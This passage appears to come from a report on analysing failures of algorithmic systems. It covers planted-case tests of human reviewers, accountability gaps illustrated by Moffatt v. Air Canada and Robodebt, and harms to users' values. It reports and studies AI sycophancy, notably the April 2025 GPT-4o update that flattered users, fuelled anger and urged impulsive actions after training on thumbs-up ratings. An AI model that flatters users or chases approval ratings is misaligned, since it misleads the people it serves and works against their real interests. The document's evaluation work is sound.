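The number of times a reviewer should override a tool depends on how often the tool is wrong. A reviewer who overturns 2% of its flags may be doing excellent work if 2% of the flags are wrong, but is failing badly if 55% are. Some official guidance still encourages counting overrides by warning that decisions may qualify as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

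Even if a reviewer overturns as many flags as the tool gets wrong, that is little evidence that she can tell which flags are wrong. If she overturned 55% of the benefits tool's flags at random, she would overturn 880 a year, which is exactly the number of wrong flags. But 396 of the flags she overturned would have been correct, and 396 wrong flags would each still stop a payment. The office couldn't tell this from its records, because an overturned flag never reaches the full check that would show whether she was right to overturn it.

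### Planting flags with known answers

A tester can test human oversight with invented applications whose correct answers are known. For example, the tester could flag 100 applications that contain no errors and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. The reviewers know that the office runs such tests but can't tell which applications are invented.

The reviewers overturn 55 of the 100 planted flags, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45 to 65. If the planted flags resemble real ones, 45% of the 880 wrong flags would stand each year, which is about 396, with a plausible range of 310 to 480. Reviewers who know the code 9999 will immediately overturn a flag based on a rent of 9,999 euros, so a test made up only of such cases would overstate their performance. The tester should also look at each reviewer's results separately, because an average of 55% can come from one reviewer who catches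 nearly every wrong flag and another who catches almost none.

A reviewer who overturned half of all flags at random, without reading any applications, would overturn about 50 of the wrong ones, which is inside the interval for the observed 55. The test therefore needs a second set of 100 planted flags that are correct, on applications with a known error.

**Signal detection theory** combines the two results. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they act. Let H be the share of wrong flags that a reviewer overturns, and FA the share of right flags that she overturns. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Measuring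 the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong flags from right ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to overturn flags, and a negative c means she overturns them readily. The next table shows three invented reviewers and how each would handle a year's flags.

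| Reviewer | Overturns of 100 wrong flags | Overturns of 100 right flags | d′ | c | Wrong flags left standing a year | Right flags overturned a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 55 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 396 | 72 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 440 | 360 |
| Lenient | 90 | 45 | 1.41 | −0.58 | 88 | 324 |

The strict reviewer's results on wrong flags are barely distinguishable from the random reviewer's, but her results on right flags show that she can tell right flags from wrong ones. The strict and lenient reviewers are equally good at this, and each gets 145 of the 200 planted cases right, but one leaves more than four times as many households without a payment as the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations of accuracy, or of agreement with the AI, miss such differences. It found that the way a system presents its support can shift people's threshold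 for acting, even when they are experts in the subject.

Which threshold is best depends on what the mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula that, applied to flags, reads:

β* = Pr(right flag) / Pr(wrong flag) × (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

The reviewer should overturn a flag when the evidence is at least β* times as likely for a wrong flag as for a right one. V_CR and V_H are the values of leaving a right flag alone and of overturning a wrong one, while C_FA and C_M are the costs of overturning a right flag and of leaving a wrong one alone. If the stakes on both sides are equal, β* is 720/880, or about 0.8. Because most flags are wrong, the reviewer should then overturn a flag even when the evidence slightly suggests it is right. The strict reviewer would be better than the lenient one only if letting an error through were more than about 1.2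 times as bad as stopping a correct payment.

The formulas can fail when there are few planted cases. A reviewer who overturns all five wrong flags has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

A failure statement for the quick review could be:

*The arrangement fails if, in any quarter and at the reviewers' normal pace, more than 20 of 100 planted wrong flags would stop an applicant's payment, or reviewers overturn more than 20 of 100 planted right flags, according to the case and payment records and in the judgement of the ombudsman.*

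Neither the strict nor the lenient reviewer meets these invented limits, and telling either to change her threshold wouldn't be enough. At a d′ of 1.41, a reviewer who overturns 20% of correct flags catches only about 71% of incorrect ones. The office would have to improve what reviewers see, what they know or how long they have.

The test depends on knowing the right answer. If the true outcome is in dispute, nobody can say whether a reviewer deferred too much to the machine. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a hiring system whose provider sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own standard for detecting unfairness, and ask whether the employer's overseer would have to follow it. They conclude that expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias for now. That seems too pessimistic for a rent that a tester has planted,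 but it may well be right for fairness.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human decision-makers correct discriminatory advice. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These people spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which represented work, and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

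In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one.

Even when the advice strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed fair and generic advice equally. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With fair advice, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With generic advice, their choices disfavoured women and Italians.

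Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, and not automation bias. Their results also show that the two dangers can occur together. The professionals ignored much of the advice, often in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences, but their decisions still reflected some of its discrimination.

The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares what the professionals achieved with what they would have achieved by always following the advice.

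| Task and advice | Average result of chosen applicants | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Lending, generic | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |

The models were trained on data from these same applicants, so the right-hand column probably overstates their performance. A bigger limitation is that professionals who decided alone did no better than chance. They saw only six facts about each stranger and got no feedback, so they had little basis for judging the advice. The experiment is strong evidence that letting a professional override a model isn't enough to prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence about reviewers who can compare a form with documents.

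The professionals' own accounts could not replace testing. They rated fair and generic advice as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were getting, and those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow its advice. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they generally prioritized their employer's perspective over challenging its norms.

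Other experiments have found more deference. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants picked three of five candidates, first without AI advice and then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. According to the headline, their choices mirrored the bias. An office therefore can't assume that its reviewers will tend to follow AI advice or that they will tend to resist it.

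### How well people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

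*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step of the agents' work.

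These are averages over many tasks, and few offices review anything quite like benefit flags. Still, the gap between the two figures means that if the city compared its staff with and without the tool, it would probably see an improvement, even if the reviewers were making the tool's results worse. So the city also has to measure the tool without reviewers.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though other differences between the studies might explain this. In the quick review, the tool could search for unusual figures while the reviewer examined material the tool can't access, such as the scanned paper form. Gaube and colleagues say the most demanding form of effective oversight is for people and AI together to outperform either alone, which goes beyond catching errors or taking over when the system fails.

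### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Green's main objection to oversight rules is that they give politicians and the public a false sense of security, because people can't reliably correct an algorithm. As a result, he argues, agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have to improve or reject. The rules also shift the blame for failures towards frontline staff.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court is relying on judges to catch its errors, which the evidence suggests they do poorly. He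 also points out that governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

His objection is strong when applied to the quick review. If 55% of a tool's flags are wrong, having a person correct them shouldn't be the main remedy. The city could raise the threshold or keep paying while it checks, and either change would protect households without relying on someone to catch the errors.

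Defenders of oversight answer that it can work if it is designed and tested. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare staff who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, but also an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation. Walter (2023) sensibly proposes using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Design can help overseers. Green himself cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. In the quick review, the screen could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded her own view.

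Testing costs money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. A single office with 1,600 flags a year can afford to test with 200 planted files. A supplier with hundreds of customers couldn't run one test for all of them, because time, authority and motive differ from office to office.

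The two positions are partly compatible. Green would replace the faith in individual reviewers with "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human review works, and obtain public approval before using it. A planted-flag test could supply part of that evidence. But even if its reviewers passed every quarter, the city would still owe applicants a justification for scoring them at all.

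## Accountability failures

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, an ombudsman, a parliament or a journalist. Each part of this relationship can fail separately, which gives the analyst a list of failure modes.

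| Link | Failure mode | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody identifiable answers for the decision | The city refers a complaint to the supplier, who refers it back |
| Obligation | Answering is voluntary | The contract lets the supplier decline questions about the model |
| Explanation | No record of what happened | The supplier updates the model and keeps no copy of the old version |
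| Questions | No forum with access | The ombudsman may read the letters but not the scores |
| Judgement | No independent judge | The benefits manager decides complaints about her own threshold |
| Consequences | Nothing happens to the actor | The ombudsman upholds 30 complaints and the office carries on as before |
| Remedy | The harmed person gets nothing | The office admits a mistake but doesn't pay the household what it lost |

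The last row covers redress, which the 2019 guidelines include under accountability. It goes beyond Bovens's definition, which covers what happens to the actor. Either can occur without the other, since a city could discipline the manager and leave the household unpaid, or pay the household and change nothing else.

Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but are still good at getting mistakes corrected. He requires only that consequences are possible, so an office that has never faced any may still be fully accountable, and a tester can't measure accountability by counting penalties.

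By this definition, publishing the model's documentation isn't accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting people beforehand isn't accountability either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, could advise against Smart Check but not stop it.

### Why output tests miss these failures

Suppose two cities use the same tool on identical applications and get identical flags. One city keeps full records and has an ombudsman who can order a payment, while the other has neither. A tester who compares the flags with the truth will get the same result in both cities.

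Many of these failures also stay hidden until something else goes wrong. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), an opinion piece from the European trade union movement, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Such records were missing on earlier shifts too, but nobody had needed them. To find these failures without waiting for an accident, an analyst has to request records and file complaints before a real household needs to.

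### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised societies. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. Each barrier corresponds to an excuse that an analyst might hear at the benefits office.

| Barrier | Excuse | What the analyst can ask for |
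|---|---|---|
| Many hands | "The supplier built it, the manager set the threshold and the council made the rules" | A name for each of these decisions |
| Bugs | "All software has faults" | The date when someone first knew of this fault, and what they did |
| The computer as scapegoat | "The system stopped your payment" | The rule that a flag stops a payment, and who approved it |
| Ownership without liability | "The model is our property, and the contract excludes claims" | The clause, and who bears the cost of a wrong flag |

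Machine learning makes some of these excuses more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can dismiss any missed tumour as an expected error. If a patient objects, the developers can call the miss a bug, and if she still objects, they can return to the error rate. The benefits office could use the tool's 10% false positive rate in the same way. But that rate depends on a threshold the manager chose and could raise, so it is partly her decision. Cooper and colleagues likewise treat a model's margin of error as the result of human choices.

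Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the machine. An article on AIhub describes Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", the position that takes the blame when an automated system fails. According to the article, people in this position also quietly correct many of the system's errors, and the system gets the credit. The caseworkers are in this position when they release wrongly stopped payments all year and then take the blame for the one they miss. A reviewer who can't overturn a flag is even more exposed to blame.

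### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think that machine learning creates responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Blame normally requires that a person could have foreseen the outcome and had some control over it. Nobody wrote the rule a trained model uses to score a particular household or could have predicted the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a related difficulty in connecting a harmed person to someone responsible when people and machines share the work.

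One reply is that organisations often choose these gaps. Cooper and colleagues attribute the four barriers to the way companies produce software and institutions adopt it, and say they are not necessarily inherent in software. They consider tracing harm through reused models a technical challenge that people can address. The supplier of the benefits tool couldn't foresee which households the tool would wrongly flag, but testing could have shown that it would wrongly flag about one in ten correct applications. The city chose to stop payments as soon as a flag appears and to sign a contract without a right to inspect the model. Someone made each of these choices on a specific date and usually signed a document.

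The reply is convincing about who must answer for a wrong flag, but less convincing about who deserves blame. Bovens writes that a forum facing the problem of many hands can hold accountable the whole organisation, its head, any of its members, or each person according to what they contributed. He considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it is hard to apply because officials often leave before anyone notices that their rules don't work.

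A household that needs its rent money doesn't have to wait until that question is settled. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for a range of harms with many contributors. Under this rule, the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it, even if nobody proves it was at fault. The city could compensate the household first and then argue with the supplier about who should bear the cost.

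### Tracing fifty decisions

A tester can find out whether the office could explain its past decisions by picking 50 of the year's 1,600 flags at random and trying to reconstruct each one. The tester should come from outside the team and use only what the office and the supplier have on file. A decision counts as traceable if the tester can establish all five items in the table. The results are invented, and each failed file appears under its first missing item.

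| Item | What counts | Files that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and threshold in use that day | 6 |
| Inputs | The data the model received, including any import errors | 3 |
| Person responsible | A named person with authority over the decision, who accepts that it was theirs | 2 |
| Reason | A recorded reason for the flag | 1 |
| Remedy | A stated way to have the decision changed | 0 |

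The tester succeeds with 38 of the 50, so the traceability result is 76%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 86%. At those rates, the office would be unable to account for roughly 230 to 600 of its flags each year.

The breakdown is more useful than the total. If the six files that lack a version are all from the three weeks after an update, the supplier probably replaced the model without recording when. The inputs may be missing because a caseworker's correction overwrites the original entry. In a file with the blank rent field, the tester would then see the corrected rent and could not tell that the model had received 9,999 euros.

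A log entry can also be wrong, so the tester should run the stored inputs through the stored version and check that the score matches. Pan and colleagues want teams to document every change to a model, prompt or workflow. Without that record, the tester can't tell which test results apply to a given flag.

Finding a recorded reason doesn't show that it is the real one. Checking that requires the fidelity test for explanations. The perfect result for remedies is even weaker evidence, because every letter contains the same paragraph about appeals, so all 50 files pass whether or not anyone has ever won an appeal. A traceability result of 76%, or even 100%, doesn't show whether anyone would face consequences for a wrong decision, since an office could keep flawless logs that no outsider is allowed to read.

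### Following a trial complaint

As in the earlier test of powers, a volunteer can contest a planted wrong decision. The city's audit office could follow one such complaint from filing to payment and date each step. An invented result might look like this:

| Working day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The volunteer files the complaint |
| 4 | The office confirms that it has received it |
| 12 | An appeals officer opens the file and asks the supplier which model version produced the score |
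| 31 | The supplier answers |
| 36 | The appeals officer reverses the decision |
| 52 | The money arrives |

The office's statistics would probably record the complaint as resolved in 36 days, but the household waited 52. The longest delay, 19 days, happened because the log lacked a version number it should have included.

One successful complaint shows only that a remedy is possible. The audit office should file several, including some that challenge a rule rather than a typing mistake, because an appeals officer may be able to correct a rent figure but not question the threshold. It should also read the last ten complaints that the ombudsman upheld and ask what the office did about each. This is an imperfect test of whether failures have consequences, but it is the best one available before a scandal occurs.

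The failure statement needs a different judge from the earlier ones, because the trial may also test the ombudsman:

*The arrangement fails if, in any year, any of ten trial applicants with a planted wrong decision is still without the money 30 working days after complaining, or the office does not look for other households affected by the same fault, according to the complaint and payment records and in the judgement of the city's audit office.*

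### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records whether each step in the accountability process worked.

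**Actor.** Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

**Record.** Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline didn't explain what kind of system the chatbot was and relied on contract terms without submitting them. Without the screenshot, the case might have depended on whatever records the airline had kept and was willing to produce.

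**Forum.** Moffatt had no lawyer and paid 125 dollars in fees. The tribunal decided the case in writing and could draw conclusions from the airline's failure to provide information. For example, it accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare because Air Canada was best placed to give a different one but did not.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars within 14 days, including interest and fees. A court could enforce the order. The decision came about 15 months after Moffatt first applied for the refund.

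The tribunal reached this result without learning why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. According to CBA National's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the airline said it had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, but the tribunal heard no evidence about this. The tribunal only had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An organisation can therefore be held to account for a system's error even if no one involved in the case can explain it.

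Pan and colleagues classify the case mainly as a component failure, and a tester could have found the wrong answer by comparing the chatbot with the airline's policy page. But that test wouldn't have shown whether a misled customer could get any money back. The order covered only Moffatt and did not require Air Canada to look for other customers who had received the same advice. It also left open whether a chatbot's developer owes anything to a customer it has no contract with.

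### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that did not use machine learning. The Australian government began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid.

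Anyone with a calculator could find this mistake, so AI opacity can't explain why the scheme lasted until 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the government's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the government wrongfully took about 721 million dollars from around 400,000 people.

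The **explanation** failed before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that an official intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. The royal commission also recommended that agencies finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. If doubts about a scheme's legality remain in a draft, an outside forum may never learn of them.

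Several accountability **forums** existed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official intentionally misled the investigation. The royal commission recommended a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman and a log of its communications with departments under investigation. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the royal commission's report criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

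**Judgement** didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many first-level tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. It adds that some people couldn't respond to the government's letters because of disability or distress. The royal commission recommended publishing important rulings of this kind and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

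Trial complaints can miss a failure that affects many people. A tester who took an invented debt to the tribunal might well have won and concluded that the remedy worked, while the government kept sending the same letters to everyone else. The failure statement for the benefits office therefore also requires a search for other affected households.

Consequences for Robodebt came late. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government settled a class action in 2020, reduced the averaged debts to zero and apologised. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* reports that the anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, partly because it couldn't impose sanctions. It later did investigate,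 and in March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It made no formal recommendations, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*.

A public finding of corruption is a consequence in Bovens's sense, because he counts damage to a person's reputation as one. But this finding came eleven years after the scheme began, too late to influence the people running it.

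### A family of its own or a condition for the others?

Robodebt's victims lost money because of a wrong and unlawful calculation, which accountability failures allowed to continue. One view is that accountability is a condition for finding and correcting other failures, so counting it as a failure family too would count the same harm twice. Bovens partly supports this view, since he sees one purpose of accountability as giving officials feedback that helps them improve.

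He also gives two other purposes, democratic control and the prevention of abuses of power, which matter even when nothing has gone wrong. A household whose form really contains an error should still be able to question the decision to stop its payment. If accountability served only to correct other failures, an office's refusal to give the household this chance would not count as a failure. That is a good reason to keep accountability as a separate family.

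This family should cover missing arrangements for holding officials to account, rather than flaws in their character. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue in officials from accountability as a mechanism by which a forum can call them to account. The benefits office might have conscientious staff who would gladly explain any decision, but an applicant can't rely on that once those staff leave.

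The analyst can avoid double counting by estimating how much longer another failure lasts because nobody has to answer for it. Suppose the code 9999 causes two wrong flags a week. If complaints reach someone who must act on them, the office might find the fault in six weeks, after 12 wrong flags. Otherwise it might take three years, after 312 wrong flags. The analyst would then count the first 12 in the import routine's row of the FMEA and the other 300 under the accountability failure.

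STPA can help find the people who could have ended the harm sooner. Rismani and colleagues say their version of the method creates traceable chains between a harm and those able to reduce it. The analyst still has to check whether anyone can require those people to act. The supplier's programmer could probably correct the import routine in an afternoon, but if the contract gives the city no right to demand a correction, the wrong flags may continue long after everyone knows the cause.

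## Failures against users' values and societal wellbeing

A system can be accurate, secure and open about its reasons and still leave its users worse off by their own standards. Suppose the city gives benefit applicants a chatbot, and a woman who is angry that her payments have stopped asks it whether she should appeal. The chatbot replies that she has every right to be angry and that an appeal is worth trying, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. She loses the appeal after two months. She had forgotten to state her partner's income, and a corrected form would have restarted the payments within a week.

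Whether the chatbot failed her depends on what she valued most: sympathy, money or a frank opinion. People may disagree about which value to apply here. For the stopped payments, nobody disputed the value of a secure income, so the analyst only had to argue about the number of days.

### Why this family is the hardest to specify

Some applicants want a blunt answer that would make others give up. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about an update it had to withdraw, OpenAI concedes that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

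Users' values also change, and the system may cause the change. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research on recommender systems that shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them. If a video app turns a casual viewer into someone who wants to watch all evening, it will score well on satisfying a preference it created. An analyst who first asks about values after months of use can't detect that change.

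People also do things with a system's help that they later reject. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some users had sent personal messages that the chatbot drafted, and later expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

One user's values can also conflict with someone else's. A man who has quarrelled with his sister may want to hear that he was right, while she wants an apology, but only he is talking to the chatbot. As in disputes between groups over fairness, knowing more about the siblings doesn't settle whose interest should come first.

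### Four criteria compared

An analyst can use four criteria to judge whether a system serves its users. The table applies them to the invented applicant.

| Criterion | What the tester measures | Result for the applicant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction ratings | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer | She approves | She doesn't yet know the consequences |
| Stated preferences | Whether the chatbot does what users asked for in advance | She had asked for short, friendly answers and got one | She couldn't foresee that she would need a warning |
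| Reflective endorsement | Whether users still want the answer once they know the relevant facts | She would rather have heard about the missing income | The conversation may have changed her standards |
| Measured wellbeing | Stress or mood, weeks later, of people with and without the chatbot | Two months without money have probably made her more anxious | A correct answer can be upsetting |

Reflective endorsement comes closest to judging the system by the user's own standards. Sharma and colleagues start from a related idea, calling a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values. A user's endorsement may be unreliable, though, because a chatbot that has persuaded her she was right has probably also persuaded her that its advice was good. A tester can reduce this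 problem by giving her the facts the chatbot left out, then showing her two answers without revealing which one she received.

Measured wellbeing doesn't depend on a user's opinion of the chatbot, but it may miss what she cares about. For example, learning that she made the mistake herself might spoil her day, but she might still want to know.

For the city's chatbot, it would make sense to base the limit on reflective endorsement and use ratings to find minor annoyances. Wellbeing measures are worth adding because they can catch serious harm that users don't connect with the chatbot.

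### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used to train the model. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

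| Check before release | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model | The data had no suitable signal for sycophancy |
| Experts trying out the model | Some found that its behaviour "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy; some worried more about tone and style |

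The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good figures against a few experts' unease. It relied on the figures, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because thumbs-up ratings, which had helped train the model, were also among the trial's measures. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the added flattery then looks like an improvement in a trial that uses the same ratings. This is a clear case of a proxy diverging from the value it is meant to measure.

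By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then announced changes to its release checks:

- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good.
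- Some updates first go to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- Release notes explain known limitations, even for small updates.

The second change matters most because it could have let the experts' unease stop the update. But OpenAI didn't say how many uneasy experts it would take to stop a release. A failure statement could set that threshold in advance, such as three of ten testers independently reporting the same problem.

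A newer model can still be much more agreeable than a person in the same position. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.5, and others with another participant. The model affirmed the person's plan, openly or implicitly, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This doesn't show that the new checks failed, because GPT-4o wasn't given the same test and agreeing with someone's donation is fairly harmless.

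Other developers have a similar problem with ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a machine.

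### Separating cause from correlation

Ratings and transcripts can't show how a conversation affected the user afterwards. To measure that effect, researchers need to randomly assign people to different conversations.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

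People who followed the advice reported greater gains in wellbeing than those who didn't. But participants chose whether to follow it, so the advice may not have caused the difference. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. The same pattern appeared in the control group, among people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies.

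The randomized comparison, however, showed no lasting advantage to talking to GPT-4o about a personal issue rather than a hobby. People assigned to discuss a personal issue felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation than those assigned to discuss a hobby, and there was no difference at the follow-up. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial doesn't show how either group would have fared without one.

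A control group also helps prevent false alarms. In each group, about 6–8% of participants developed clinically relevant symptoms of depression or anxiety or became reliably worse. Without the control group, a critic could have blamed the advice for all of these cases.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. The users' ratings therefore favoured the model that was worse for the other person in the conflict.

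The other model disapproved of what users had done, so part of the difference may come from its criticism rather than the flattery. The researchers wanted a neutral version too, but found that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured people's intentions, which may not last. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people trusted GPT-5.5 more than they trusted human advisers, but its advice had no clear effect on their decisions. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. With roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few pounds.

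The same experiment suggests that testers need to observe what a model advises in conversations with people, because its answers to a questionnaire can be very different. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90.

In a longer trial, Akbulut and colleagues gave 992 people relationship advice on five consecutive days, from models that either used personal information about them or did not. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. But every group used a chatbot and answered questions about it each day, so the questions may have caused some of the change. As with the experts' unease at OpenAI, people also noticed a problem by looking. The researchers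 read conversations from an earlier pilot with 119 people, noticed the model making participants more emotional, and changed its instructions.

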